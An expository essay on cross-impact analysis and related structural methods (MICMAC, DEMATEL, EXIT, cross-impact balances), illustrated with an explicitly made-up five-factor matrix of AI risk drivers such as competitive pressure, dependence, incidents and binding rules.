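# Cross-impact analysis and related systems methods for AI risk scenarios with delayed effects

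## What a cross-impact matrix records

Cross-impact analysis is a family of methods for studying futures in which many developments affect one another. Analysts list the elements of a system, judge how strongly each element acts on each of the others, and record their judgements in a square table called the cross-impact matrix. They then use the matrix to work out which elements matter most, or which combinations of developments are consistent with one another. Planners have applied the methods to many subjects, including air traffic, nuclear power, public health and the energy transition.

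The causes of artificial intelligence (AI) risks act on one another in this way. A risk register, which lists each hazard with an estimate of its likelihood and severity, treats the hazards as independent. Suppose competition between developers speeds up the release of new systems. Hospitals and power companies build those systems into their daily work, so a failure does more harm than it would have before. Legislators respond to the harm with binding rules, which slow the developers down. A register could list all of these items and still leave out the chain from competition to harm, the feedback from harm to competition, and the timing. For example, if a law takes two years to pass, it applies to systems newer than the ones that failed.

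People can't reliably trace a dozen such influences in their heads. They also can't easily write equations for them, since much of the knowledge about politics and institutions exists only in words. In *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis*, Weimer-Jehle (2023) places his own method between plain reflection and mathematical simulation, and remarks that few other methods serve this middle ground.

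According to *Cross-Impact Method* (Gordon, 1994), Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed cross-impact analysis in 1966 and built it into *Future*, a game that the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company gave away as a promotion for its hundredth anniversary. Each card described one future event and its probability, and players rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether the event happened. If it did, they turned the card over and read how far the event raised or lowered the probabilities of other events. In 1968 Gordon and Hayward programmed the procedure at the University of California, Los Angeles, with impact coefficients from −10 to +10 and a formula that turned each coefficient into a change of probability. The computer played the game many times and counted how often each event occurred. Other authors soon extended the method beyond events. Julius Kane, for example, published a version in 1972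 for quantities that rise and fall over time.

### Factors, states and scores

A *factor* is one element of the system, such as competitive pressure. Some authors write "variable" or "descriptor" instead. Factors can be very broad. For example, the Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* treats each whole global system in its model of interacting crises as a single factor. Gordon warns that any influence analysts leave off the list is absent from the study, but each factor they add requires more judgements. With *n* factors, analysts must judge *n*² − *n* ordered pairs, which is 20 for five factors, 90 for ten and 1,560 for forty.

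A *state* is a value that a factor can take. *Using cause-effect graphs to elicit expert knowledge for cross-impact balance analysis* (Stankov, Useche and colleagues, 2021) examines urban health in Latin America using eleven factors, including car use and street safety, each with two states, low and high. Other studies use three or more states, or set numerical cut-offs between them. A *scenario* is a combination of one state for every factor. Five factors with two states each allow 2⁵ = 32 scenarios.

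A *cross-impact score* is a number, assigned by judgment, for the direction and strength of one factor's direct effect on another. A plus sign means that a rise in the first factor pushes the second up, and a minus sign means that it pushes the second down. The sign doesn't indicate whether the effect is welcome, so an influence that increases serious accidents has a plus. The size of the number gives the strength, on a scale that varies from author to author. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) finds −3 to +3 sufficient in most cases. The German biochemist Frederic Vester used levels from 0 to 3, which the University of Sussex's *Influence Matrix* describes in words. At level 1 a strong change in one factor causes only a weak change in the other, at level 2 the two changes match, and at level 3 a weak change causes a strong one.

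These scores rank influences without measuring their size. Ross, Gershenzon and Kleefeld (2026) point out in *Beyond Consistent Scenarios* that analysts add the scores as if the steps between them were equal, although the scores do not formally have this property. How much this matters depends on the calculation. A *consistent scenario* is one in which no factor is pushed towards a different state by the others. Doubling every score in a matrix leaves its consistent scenarios unchanged, but stretching only the top of the scale, so that a 3 counts for five times as much as a 1, can produce different ones.

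The *lag* is the time between a change in one factor and its effect on another, and the *horizon* is the length of time that the scenarios cover. An influence whose lag exceeds the horizon has no effect within the scenarios, however high its score. An ordinary cross-impact matrix does not record lags, so anyone who wants to include them must record them alongside the scores.

### An illustrative matrix for AI

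The matrix below is illustrative. No expert panel or data set stands behind its numbers, which serve only to show how the methods work. It has five factors:

- C, frontier capability: what the most capable AI systems can do.
- P, competitive pressure: how hard rivals press developers to move fast.
- D, dependence: how far critical services such as hospitals, banks and power grids rely on AI.
- I, serious incidents: how often AI systems cause or enable grave harm, and how grave the harm is.
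- R, binding rules: how strictly the law constrains the development and use of AI.

Each row lists the influences a factor exerts, and each column lists those it receives. A score of 1 means a weak influence, 2 a moderate one and 3 a strong one. The number in brackets is the lag in years, where 0 means the effect arrives within the same year.

| From ↓ / to → | C | P | D | I | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
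| **C** Frontier capability | – | +2 (0) | +3 (1) | +1 (0) | +1 (3) |
| **P** Competitive pressure | +3 (1) | – | +2 (1) | +1 (1) | 0 |
| **D** Dependence on AI in critical services | +1 (1) | +1 (2) | – | +2 (3) | +1 (3) |
| **I** Serious incidents | 0 | 0 | −1 (0) | – | +3 (2) |
| **R** Binding rules | −1 (2) | −2 (2) | −1 (2) | −2 (3) | – |

The entry +2 (3) in row D, column I means that when critical services come to depend more on AI, serious incidents increase moderately about three years later. The entry −1 (0) in row I, column D means that when serious incidents increase, critical services depend slightly less on AI within the same year, perhaps because operators switch a system off or postpone a contract. Analysts judge each direction separately because the two effects can differ in sign, strength and lag, as they do here. The entry −2 (2) in row R, column P means that stricter binding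 rules moderately reduce competitive pressure about two years later. This reduction is relative to the level there would otherwise have been, so competitive pressure can still rise under strict rules if other factors raise it more.

A table with one number for each pair of factors treats the effect of a factor's low state as the mirror image of the effect of its high state. But strict rules may well prevent incidents without lax rules causing them to the same degree. Stankov and colleagues suspect that experts give such mirror-image answers when nothing prompts them to consider other kinds of relationship. Cross-impact balances (CIB), Weimer-Jehle's method for finding consistent scenarios, avoids the problem by scoring states instead of whole factors, which requires four numbers for every pair of two-state factors. A table of pairs also can't record an influence that depends on a third factor.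 For example, incidents might lead to rules only while competitive pressure is low. Gordon acknowledges that such three-way effects may be the important ones, but collecting judgements about them would take far more work.

### Chains and loops

An *indirect influence* is an effect that reaches a factor through one or more others. In the illustrative matrix, competitive pressure scores zero for direct influence on binding rules, but it raises incidents after one year, and incidents raise binding rules two years after that. Pressure therefore leads to rules after three years.

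A chain that returns to its starting point forms a loop. A *reinforcing loop* amplifies a change. For example, higher capability raises competitive pressure (+2), and pressure raises capability (+3), so an initial rise in capability leads to a further rise. A *balancing loop* counteracts a change. For example, more incidents bring stricter rules (+3), and stricter rules reduce incidents (−2). A loop is balancing if it has an odd number of minus signs and reinforcing if it has an even number, including zero.

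Counting the minus signs in a loop sometimes gives an unexpected result. In the illustrative matrix, incidents reduce dependence (−1), dependence increases the demand for rules (+1), and rules reduce incidents (−2). Two minus signs make this a reinforcing loop. An incident leads critical services to rely less on AI, the lower dependence weakens the case for regulation, and the weaker rules allow more incidents. This loop would probably not prevail, because incidents also raise the demand for rules directly and much more strongly. A reader going through the matrix cell by cell would be unlikely to notice it.

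The time each loop takes is the sum of its lags. The loop between capability and competitive pressure takes one year (0 + 1), and the loop between incidents and rules takes five (2 + 3). Growth in capability and pressure can therefore feed on itself five times before the first correction through rules reaches incidents. A longer balancing loop runs from capability through dependence, incidents and rules back to capability, and takes eight years (1 + 3 + 2 + 2). Scenarios with a five-year horizon would leave out this loop's effect on capability. They would still include some restraint from a shorter balancing loop, which runs from capability straight to incidents, then to rules and back (0 + 2 + 2 = 4 years), but its first link has a weak score of +1, compared with +3 for the longer loop.

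### Why only direct influences may go in

The matrix already records the indirect effect of competitive pressure on binding rules through two links: +1 from pressure to incidents, and +3 from incidents to rules. It would therefore be an error for a member of an expert panel to put a +2 in the empty cell from pressure to rules on the grounds that pressure makes developers cut corners, which causes incidents, which bring regulation. Each step of that argument is sound, but the score would count the same effect twice.

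In a scenario where capability, pressure, dependence and incidents are all high, the direct pushes towards stricter rules add up to 1 + 0 + 1 + 3 = 5. Adding the extra score of 2 raises the total to 7, although nothing in the scenario has changed. Those 2 points count a second time an effect that is already included through incidents.

The error spreads further in methods that calculate chains. A common procedure multiplies the scores along each path and adds the products. For two-step paths from pressure to rules, the result is 3 × 1 = 3 through capability, 2 × 1 = 2 through dependence and 1 × 3 = 3 through incidents, or 8 in all. An analyst who also enters +2 as a direct score counts part of this sum twice. Because rules reduce pressure (−2), the false score also creates a loop that duplicates the genuine balancing loop from pressure through incidents to rules and back. The system then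 looks better at correcting itself than the panel's reasoning implies. If the panel also gives the new cell a short lag, the correction comes too early.

Jacques Arcade, Michel Godet and two colleagues wrote *Structural Analysis with the MICMAC Method & Actors' Strategy with MACTOR Method*, a guide to structural analysis, the French tradition of ranking factors by their influence. They tell panels to enter only direct influences, and to leave a cell empty when the influence passes through another factor on the list. They also warn against scoring an influence between two factors that move together only because a third acts on both. In the illustrative matrix, a rise in capability increases both competitive pressure and incidents within the same year. Pressure and incidents would therefore tend to rise together, but that is no reason to fill the cell from incidents to pressure.

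By this rule, whether an influence is direct depends on the list of factors. The +3 from incidents to rules is direct only because no listed factor comes between them. If the panel added public alarm as a sixth factor, and believed that incidents lead to rules only by alarming the public, it would have to set that cell to zero and score the two new links. A factor can also act on another both directly and through a chain. Capability has its own +1 on rules, on the assumption that legislators react to what the systems can do as well as to accidents. To check such a score, the panel can imagine that incidents and dependence stay the same and ask whether higher capability would still bring stricter rules. Stankov and colleagues used a simpler check, asking experts who knew causal diagrams whether they could draw a direct arrow from one factor to the other.

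A crowded matrix is a warning sign. Arcade and colleagues report from experience that a satisfactory matrix, which may list as many as 80 factors, has about 20 per cent of its cells filled. The illustrative matrix has scores in 17 of its 20 cells. Five broad factors naturally affect one another more often than 80 narrow ones, but a real panel that filled so many cells should go back and look for chains among them.

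Each cell records only a direct influence, but analysis of the whole matrix still captures chains of indirect influence. Weimer-Jehle demonstrates this with an invented circle of five acquaintances who influence one another's opinions. Tom and Ray have no direct influence on each other, yet they hold the same opinion in both consistent scenarios because the influence of others connects them. It is a mistake to read the cells as if they already contained these chains because, as Ross and colleagues show, sustained pressure on one factor can set off reactions elsewhere that eventually reverse its first effect, and no single score shows the reversal. Someone monitoring a policy with the raw scores alone could mistake such a temporary setback for failure.

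### What analysts want from the matrix

Analysts use such a matrix to get four different results. Some want to find the drivers, the factors that exert more influence than average and receive less. They add up the rows and columns (the active and passive sums), although *Stability of cross impact matrices* shows numerically that the ranking can change significantly when indirect paths are also counted. Others want consistent scenarios, so they search all possible combinations of states for the few that the influences between factors would keep unchanged. Gordon and Hayward's program estimated probabilities, calculating how likely each event was after other events had raised or lowered its chances. Analysts who want behaviour over time step the matrix through successive periods to see in what order the factors change and what a shock leads to. *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*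 (2026) does this for exploration and stress-testing.

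## The case for finding drivers by adding up influences

A list of drivers is the easiest to get of the results analysts want from a matrix, because it takes only addition. The French tradition of structural analysis goes back to the early 1970s, when Duperrin and Godet's *Méthode de hiérarchisation des éléments d'un système* ranked the elements of the nuclear energy system in its social setting. Godet later developed the procedure into MICMAC, a French acronym for a cross-impact matrix with multiplication applied to a classification. It is still popular. Balouli (2026) counted 921 English-language articles on it from 2016 to 2025 and found that authors now mostly combine it with other techniques.

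Its users' first argument is that it takes little effort from experts. A model with 20 factors needs at most 380 scores, according to Panula-Ontto's *Probabilistic Logics in Foresight*, a doctoral thesis that compares methods of this kind. Experts need no training in probability and consider only two factors at a time. Methods that score states instead of whole factors need many more judgements. If each of the 20 factors had three states, every ordered pair of factors would need nine scores, or 3,420 in all.

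A quick count of influences can therefore save work later. Broll, Blumberg and Weber (2020), in *Constructing Consistent Energy Scenarios using Cross Impact Matrices*, used one to plan the expansion of electricity grids. They reduced a long list of factors to a few drivers and asked experts for detailed scores between only those drivers' states, which gave them four consistent scenarios up to 2050. With 20 factors reduced to six, the two rounds would need 380 + 270 = 650 scores, instead of the 3,420 needed to score all 20 in detail.

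The method is also easy to check, because anyone who doubts a factor's rank can look along its row and dispute the score responsible. The ranking also helps people decide where to act. A change to a factor that exerts much influence and receives little will spread widely, and the rest of the system will do little to undo it.

The exercise still takes considerable work. Arcade and colleagues estimate almost 5,000 questions for 70 factors, a seminar of two to three days with no more than 12 people, and three to six months for the whole study. They report that about 80 per cent of the results confirm what the group already thought, and they see this as partial validation of the method. This is weak support, since the same group supplied the scores. They argue more persuasively that the value lies in the remaining 20 per cent, which surprise the participants and lead them to re-examine the matrix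 to find out why.

### Active and passive sums

Let aᵢⱼ be the score for the direct influence of factor i on factor j. The two sums are:

- active sum of factor i = Σⱼ |aᵢⱼ|, the total of its row
- passive sum of factor i = Σⱼ |aⱼᵢ|, the total of its column

The vertical bars remove the minus signs, so a score of −2 counts as 2. In the illustrative matrix, the row for binding rules has scores of −1, −2, −1 and −2, which gives an active sum of 6.

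Analysts then plot each factor on a chart, with its passive sum on the horizontal axis and its active sum on the vertical axis. Two lines, one at the average passive sum and one at the average active sum, divide the chart into four fields. The two averages are always equal because the rows and columns add up the same scores. Drivers lie at the top left, critical factors at the top right, dependent factors at the bottom right and buffering factors at the bottom left.

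Gräßler and Scholle (2016), in *Enhancing Scenario Technique by Time-Variant Impacts*, describe two further measures that the German scenario planner Gausemeier uses. His impulse index is the active sum divided by the passive sum, and shows whether a factor mostly pushes or mostly follows. His dynamic index is the two sums multiplied together, and shows how entangled a factor is with the rest. The illustrative matrix, with its lags left out, gives these values:

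| Factor | Active sum | Passive sum | Quotient | Product | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C Frontier capability | 7 | 5 | 1.40 | 35 | driver |
| P Competitive pressure | 6 | 5 | 1.20 | 30 | driver |
| D Dependence | 5 | 7 | 0.71 | 35 | dependent |
| I Serious incidents | 4 | 6 | 0.67 | 24 | dependent |
| R Binding rules | 6 | 5 | 1.20 | 30 | driver |
| Average | 5.6 | 5.6 | | | |

Capability, competitive pressure and binding rules are drivers, and dependence and incidents are dependent factors. No factor is critical or buffering. The product nevertheless puts dependence level with capability at the top, which an analyst who looked only at the four groups would miss. Gräßler and Scholle complain that the choice between such measures follows rules of thumb, so that the selection of key factors relies heavily on the user's experience. (They also show that the sums change with the horizon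 once scores have lags.)

A driver is useful for intervention only if somebody can change it. Arcade and colleagues warn that many of the most influential factors belong to the system's environment, where nobody in the system controls them and they act mainly as inertia. In the illustrative matrix, binding rules and frontier capability are both drivers, but a legislature can set only the rules. Acting on a critical factor tends to cause effects that feed back on it, and these may strengthen or cancel the original change. Dependent factors make good indicators because they respond to changes elsewhere.

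The advice on buffering factors is less convincing. The practitioners' guide *impact analysis* says these factors can absorb change, but their two low sums show only that they have few or weak links with the others on the list. Arcade and colleagues likewise describe them as more or less disconnected from the system, and add that some can still serve as secondary levers.

### Counting indirect influence

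A factor with a small active sum can still matter a lot if the one factor it affects strongly influences others. MICMAC accounts for this indirect influence by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by itself. If the matrix contains only ones and zeros, each cell of the squared matrix gives the number of two-step chains from the row factor to the column factor, each cell of the cubed matrix gives the number of three-step chains, and so on. With graded scores, the scores along each chain are multiplied together, and each cell gives the sum of these products. For example, the cell from competitive pressure to binding rules is 8.

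There is a shortcut for the row totals. A factor's two-step active sum is each of its scores multiplied by the active sum of the factor it acts on. For competitive pressure this is 3 × 7 + 2 × 5 + 1 × 4 = 35, and for binding rules 1 × 7 + 2 × 6 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 4 = 32. The full results for the illustrative matrix are:

| Factor | Active sum, direct | Active sum, two steps | Passive sum, direct | Passive sum, two steps |
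|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 7 | 37 | 5 | 27 |
| P | 6 | 35 | 5 | 27 |
| D | 5 | 27 | 7 | 36 |
| I | 4 | 23 | 6 | 34 |
| R | 6 | 32 | 5 | 30 |
| Average | 5.6 | 30.8 | 5.6 | 30.8 |

Pressure now ranks above rules, with which it was tied, because it acts strongly on capability, the factor with the largest active sum. All five factors stay in their groups, but rules only just remain a driver, with an active sum of 32 and a passive sum of 30 against an average of 30.8 for both. Including three-step and four-step chains does not change the order of the active sums.

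MICMAC repeats the multiplication until the ranking stops changing. Arcade and colleagues expect this to happen with chains of four or five steps, and their software never goes beyond the ninth power. Panula-Ontto found another passage in Godet's work, according to which the ranking settles at the seventh or eighth power.

Rankings from real matrices can change more than those from the illustrative one. Arcade and colleagues give both rankings for a 65-factor study of an African country. Economic management capacity came first in both. The quality of state intervention rose from eighth to second and the results of public aid from tenth to third, while rapid urbanisation fell from second to seventh and the quality of economic infrastructure from 15th to 31st. A planner who used only the direct scores would have given more attention to infrastructure and less to aid.

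The second ranking isn't necessarily better. In the illustrative matrix, the scores add up to 28, the two-step products to 154, the three-step products to 847 and the four-step products to 4,658. The direct influences, the only ones anyone judged, make up half a per cent of the four totals combined. This is counterintuitive, because we would expect an influence to weaken as it passes through more factors. Panula-Ontto objects that MICMAC ranks factors by their indirect effects alone, although direct effects may matter more for most of them. He also objects that a ranking can't show whether the first factor dominates the system or is only slightly ahead of the second.

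Other procedures weight the chains differently. DEMATEL, short for Decision Making Trial and Evaluation Laboratory, first divides every score by the largest row or column sum, which is 7 in the illustrative matrix. This makes longer chains count for less and less, so the analyst can add chains of every length to the direct scores and normally get a finite total. In that matrix, direct influences make up about a fifth of the total, and the groups are the same as before. ADVIAN, short for Advanced Impact Analysis, adds up the row and column sums from each multiplication, so the ranking doesn't have to stabilize.

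### Rankings that change and rankings that never settle

The 2022 study *Stability of cross impact matrices* tested Godet's expectation of a stable ranking. It found that the groups can change along with the ranks, and that a stable state does not always exist. Instability becomes less likely as the number of direct influences between the factors increases.

Part of the illustrative matrix shows how a ranking can fail to settle. If we keep only the long loop from capability to dependence (3), then to incidents (2), rules (3) and back to capability (1), ignoring the minus sign, the active sums of the four factors are 3, 2, 3 and 1, in that order. Chains of two steps give 6, 6, 3 and 3, chains of three steps give 18, 6, 9 and 6, and chains of four steps give 18 for every factor. The pattern then repeats every four steps, with values 18 times larger each time. Incidents therefore keep going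 from a tie for first place at one chain length to a tie for last at the next, and computing longer chains doesn't settle the ranking.

The Perron–Frobenius theorem, a standard result on matrices without negative numbers, gives a condition that rules this out. The proportions between the sums converge if every factor can reach every other by some chain, and if the lengths of the loops have no common divisor greater than one. The loop above fails the second requirement because its only length is four. Restoring the weak direct influence of capability on incidents adds a three-step loop, and the ranking then converges, though slowly. Incidents and dependence still swap places between the tenth and eleventh powers, after MICMAC stops. Matrices with many scores usually contain loops of many lengths, which fits the study's finding that they are safer.

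*Stability of cross impact matrices* advises managers whose matrix has no stable state to add more influences, on the assumption that the first list was incomplete. This is reasonable if someone has forgotten an influence, but risky as a routine, because a panel that keeps looking for scores to add until the ranking settles will be tempted to enter indirect effects as direct ones.

To test how often the rankings change, Tripathi, Bachmann and the same two colleagues generated about 600,000 random matrices in a companion paper, *Analyzing Cross-impact Matrices for Managerial Decision-making Problems with the DEMATEL Approach*. The matrices had 20 to 100 factors and scores from 1 to 3, with between 5 and 100 per cent of the cells filled. For each index, quotient and product, they ranked the factors once from the direct scores and once from the DEMATEL totals, then measured how well the two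 rankings agreed on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. The highest agreement was about 0.99 for each index. The lowest was 0.62 for one index and 0.66 for the other, both in matrices with few scores.

They also counted the factors that switched between mostly influencing other factors and mostly being influenced by them. When a quotient of exactly 1 separated the two roles, at least one factor switched in more than half of the matrices with 5 to 25 per cent of their cells filled. However, fewer than 1 per cent of matrices had more than a tenth of their factors switch. Most of the switches disappeared when the researchers treated factors with a quotient near 1 as neutral.

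These figures are based on random numbers, and Tripathi and colleagues used no negative scores. They still matter in practice because Arcade and colleagues consider it satisfactory to fill 20 per cent of cells, which is within the range where roles changed most often. A panel that follows the rules and enters only direct influences will usually produce the kind of matrix for which direct sums are least reliable. The illustrative matrix has a far higher share of filled cells, so the fact that its groups did not change is no evidence that they would stay the same in a larger, sparser matrix.

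There is also no single correct way to count indirect influence. *Analytical comparison of cross impact steady state, DEMATEL, and page rank* compared the stable ranking with the rankings from DEMATEL and PageRank, the algorithm Google built to rank web pages by their links. The three rankings differed notably because each method makes different assumptions about how influence travels. An analyst who reports a ranking should at least state the assumptions behind it.

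### Influences that cancel out

Leaving out the signs makes sense for a first look. Someone who wants to know where pressure on the system would have a large effect cares about the size of each influence, and can read its direction from the cell afterwards. Binding rules are a driver in the illustrative matrix because they hold other factors back, which is a good reason to pay attention to them.

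The defence doesn't work for chains. When one chain raises a factor and another lowers it, the two partly cancel, but a method that ignores signs adds them up. Panula-Ontto and Piirainen (2018) therefore designed EXIT, the Express Cross-Impact Technique, as an alternative to MICMAC. EXIT keeps the signs and reports each factor's influence on every other factor separately. It divides every score by the highest score allowed, multiplies the results along each chain, and adds up the products for all chains from one factor to another that include no factor twice.

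In Panula-Ontto's example from the Finnish energy system, a higher electricity price directly encourages wind and solar power (+3/4). It also makes subsidies for renewable energy less likely (−3/4), and subsidies encourage wind and solar power (+3/4). The indirect effect is −3/4 × 3/4 = −9/16, so the total effect is only +3/16.

In the illustrative matrix, the same calculation shows that higher capability slightly reduces competitive pressure in the end, with all eleven chains adding up to −0.17. The direct score of +2 becomes +0.67, and the chain through dependence adds 0.33. Most of the other chains pass through binding rules and are negative. The largest runs from capability to dependence, incidents, rules and then pressure, and contributes −0.44. With the signs removed, the chains would add up to 2.27, and capability would seem to drive pressure very strongly. The negative total is not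 reassuring, though, because that largest negative chain takes eight years, while the direct effect arrives within one.

EXIT also has limitations. A five-factor matrix has up to 16 chains between any two factors, but a 20-factor matrix has up to about 17 quadrillion, so the software calculates the short chains in full and estimates the rest from a sample. EXIT also leaves out loops. Panula-Ontto excludes them because EXIT treats each factor as a statement that will turn out true or false, and once a statement is known to be true, its indirect effects can't make it any truer. This makes sense for statements such as "new nuclear plants will be constructed", but less so for quantities such as capability and competitive pressure, which can keep raising each other. Analysts who think the loops matter most can use DEMATEL, which includes them.

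### What the scores can bear

Adding up scores treats the steps between them as equal, and multiplying scores along chains depends on this assumption even more. The table below shows how the choice of scale affects the groups in the illustrative matrix. It compares the original scores, a stretched scale in which a strong influence counts as 5, and a scale that counts each influence only as present or absent, as is usual in MICMAC.

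| Factor | Strong = 3 | Strong = 5 | Present or absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | driver | critical | driver |
| P | driver | driver | buffering |
| D | dependent | dependent | critical |
| I | dependent | buffering | dependent |
| R | driver | dependent | driver |

Every factor changes group at least once, even though no judgement about which of two influences is stronger has been reversed. Binding rules change from a driver to a dependent factor, which would reverse the advice to a legislature.

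Defenders can reply that good scales define their steps. The University of Sussex describes Vester's levels in words, which gives experts a definite standard for each score. In EXIT, experts are meant to treat the numbers as proportions from the start, so that +4 is twice as strong as +2. Both rules guide the scoring, but a panel may not be able to follow them, and Vester's wording doesn't make the step from 1 to 2 equal to the step from 2 to 3. Some authors replace single numbers with fuzzy numbers, which represent a vague range.

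An easier precaution is to recalculate the sums under several scales and keep only the findings that hold under all of them. In the illustrative matrix, there are four: capability exerts more influence than average, incidents exert less, dependence receives more than average, and pressure receives less. This is less informative than a list of three drivers, but it doesn't depend on how the scores are spaced. Factors near a dividing line, such as rules in this matrix, can also change group when a single score changes by one point.

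### What goes on the list

The sums also reflect how finely the panel has divided the subject. Suppose the panel splits serious incidents into accidents and deliberate misuse, gives each the same scores as the original factor, and enters no influence between the two. Every factor that affects incidents now has that influence counted twice. The active sum of dependence rises from 5 to 7, and its passive sum from 7 to 8. For rules, the active sum rises from 6 to 8 and the passive sum from 5 to 8. The average is now 6.3, so dependence and rules both become critical factors, and accidents and misuse become buffering ones, even though the panel has learned nothing new about AI.

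This is a danger for AI risk, where a panel of security specialists might list six kinds of misuse and a single factor called "regulation", while lawyers might list six kinds of regulation and a single factor called "misuse". Arcade and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend starting with as complete a list as possible, then merging, splitting and deleting factors until all have similar breadth, with a written definition for each. They also recommend including people from many disciplines, interviewing outsiders, and having a steering committee look for gaps. They admit that a group can agree and still be wrong. These steps should make a lopsided list less likely, although "similar breadth" remains a matter of judgement. Repeating the sums with a few factors merged or split would show how much the results depend on that judgement.

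### Influence is not importance

Serious incidents have the lowest active sum and the lowest product in the illustrative matrix, yet they are the harm the analysis is meant to help prevent. A catastrophe that left no functioning institutions would have an even lower active sum, because its row would be almost empty with nothing left to influence. Gräßler and Scholle report that the German scenario author Reibnitz treats drivers and critical factors as more important than dependent ones. An analyst who shortened an AI risk list on that principle would remove serious incidents and keep their causes.

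Defenders answer that structural analysis is meant to show what moves the system, not to measure harm. It is the first stage of a longer process, and its users go on to build scenarios about where the system might go. Panula-Ontto acknowledges that the output is often too abstract to support a decision directly. This defence is fair but incomplete, because someone still has to decide separately which outcomes matter and keep those on the list whatever their sums.

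Once analysts have chosen a harm, they can use pairwise methods to find which factors influence it most, which is more useful than finding the most influential factor overall. The last column below shows each factor's total influence on serious incidents in the illustrative matrix, calculated over all chains, as in EXIT.

| Factor | Active sum | Direct score on incidents | Total influence on incidents |
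|---|---|---|---|
| C | 7 | +1 | +0.75 |
| P | 6 | +1 | +1.11 |
| D | 5 | +2 | +0.47 |
| R | 6 | −2 | −2.80 |

Capability has the largest active sum, but competitive pressure does more to raise incidents because it also works through capability and dependence. Dependence has the highest positive direct score but the smallest total, since greater dependence also brings stricter rules. Binding rules have by far the strongest effect, all of it downwards, because they reduce incidents directly and also reduce each of the other three factors that cause them. For a government concerned with catastrophe, this column is more useful than the active sums. However, all the doubts about the scores apply to it too, and it gives a chain that takes seven years to reduce incidents the same weight as one that works immediately.

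## The case for searching for self-consistent scenarios

A legislature can't tell from a list of drivers, such as binding rules and frontier capability, whether very capable systems and strict rules can coexist for long, or what level of serious incidents would accompany them. Cross-impact balances (CIB) addresses this question by searching for scenarios in which the drivers' states sustain one another. Weimer-Jehle developed the method in 2001 for a study of the liberalisation of European electricity markets and published it in 2006. The *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab* web page of ZIRIUS, a research centre at the University of Stuttgart, lists energy, climate and sustainability research as typical fields for CIB.

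The usual alternative to searching for self-consistent scenarios is for a group of experts to discuss the main trends and agree on a few combinations that intuitively seem to fit together. In his 2023 book, Weimer-Jehle argues that this asks too much of them. Ten factors have 90 possible influences on one another, and about half usually matter, so the group has to weigh some 45 at once. With three states for each factor, there are about 59,000 combinations, and a workshop can discuss only a handful. He also cites the psychologist George Miller, who concluded in 1956 that people can handle about seven items at a time. Miller's evidence came from tasks such as telling stimuli apart and repeating lists, which are quite different from weighing influences, but the number of combinations is enough to support the argument.

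A second argument comes from clinical psychology. Since the 1950s, researchers have compared experts' predictions about individual cases with those of fixed formulas, and the formulas have generally done better. Vanessa Schweizer, who studies how to integrate knowledge from different fields, compares CIB to the formula and the scenario workshop to the case conference. The comparison is suggestive, but psychologists could check their formulas against what happened to the patients, and nobody can yet do that for a scenario set in 2050.

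### Scores between states

Because CIB scores states instead of whole factors, the five illustrative factors need 80 scores. Their matrix has only 20 cells, so we need a rule to derive the 80 scores from them. A high source adds its signed score to the target's high state and subtracts it from the target's low state, and a low source does the reverse. For example, high capability gives high dependence +3 and low dependence −3, while low capability gives high dependence −3 and low dependence +3.

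The *impact balance* of a factor shows how strongly the other factors, in their present states, support each of its own states. If zᵢ is the state of factor i in a scenario and Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l) is the score that this state gives to state l of factor j, then the support for state l is:

θⱼ(l) = Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l)

A scenario is consistent if θⱼ(zⱼ) ≥ θⱼ(l) for every factor j and every state l, which means that each factor is in the state with the most support, or tied for the most.

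This is the balance of serious incidents in the illustrative scenario where all five factors are high:

| Source and its state | Support for low incidents | Support for high incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, high | −1 | +1 |
| Competitive pressure, high | −1 | +1 |
| Dependence, high | −2 | +2 |
| Binding rules, high | +2 | −2 |
| Total | −2 | +2 |

High incidents have more support than low incidents, so incidents are in the right state. The other factors are too, because their high states receive 3 for capability, 1 for pressure, 3 for dependence and 5 for rules, while their low states receive the same numbers with a minus sign, so the scenario is consistent.

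Only two of the 32 possible scenarios are consistent, the one with all five factors high and the one with all five low. Pressure's effect on capability has a score of 3, which outweighs the combined scores of dependence and rules (1 + 1), so capability must match pressure in any consistent scenario. If both are high, they push dependence up regardless of the other factors. The three together push incidents up even under strict rules, and high incidents then push rules up. If pressure and capability are both low, the same steps push dependence, incidents and rules down.

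This result is more robust than the list of drivers in that the two consistent scenarios are the same on all three scales compared in the previous section.

### Following a scenario until it settles

Analysts can find consistent scenarios by checking every combination of states, or by starting from any combination and repairing it through *succession*. Succession moves each factor that isn't in its best-supported state into that state, recalculates the balances and repeats. Because the number of combinations is finite, the process must eventually reach either a consistent scenario or a cycle of scenarios that repeats forever.

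Suppose capability, pressure and dependence are high while incidents and rules are still low. The illustrative matrix then gives this path:

| Step | C | P | D | I | R | Factor in the wrong state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | high | high | high | low | low | incidents (high +6, low −6) |
| 1 | high | high | high | high | low | rules (high +5, low −5) |
| 2 | high | high | high | high | high | none |

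Incidents turn high first. Rules turn high only afterwards, because a low level of incidents keeps them low. The path ends with all five factors high.

These steps have no duration, because the calculation doesn't use the lags in the illustrative matrix. The path gives at most an order of events, so nothing justifies reading each step as a year.

Even the order in which factors change depends on how the analyst updates them. Weimer-Jehle describes four procedures in his 2009 paper. The usual one changes every misplaced factor at once. Another moves each factor only to a neighbouring state, a third changes only the factor most strongly pushed to change, and a fourth changes only the first misplaced factor on a list that runs from fast factors to slow ones. All four have the same consistent scenarios, but from the same start they can pass through different states and end with different results.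 For example, suppose the illustrative system starts with capability, dependence and incidents high, and competitive pressure and rules low. If we change every misplaced factor at once, all factors are low after four steps. If we change only the factors most strongly pushed to change, which are competitive pressure and rules in a tie, all factors are high after one step.

This also affects what we can infer from a scenario's weight, Weimer-Jehle's term for the number of starting points that lead to it. When everything is updated at once, 16 of the 32 starting points lead to one illustrative scenario and 16 to the other, but this doesn't show that the two are equally likely.

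### Holding one factor fixed

CIB can also show what happens if someone fixes one factor regardless of the others, which Weimer-Jehle calls intervention analysis. If a government could keep competitive pressure low, the illustrative matrix would have only one consistent scenario, with every factor low. If it kept rules strict instead, there would be two, one with all the other factors high and one with them all low. From the starting point in the table above, strict rules alone would not keep incidents low, because capability, pressure and dependence push incidents up by 1 + 1 + 2, while rules push them down by only 2.

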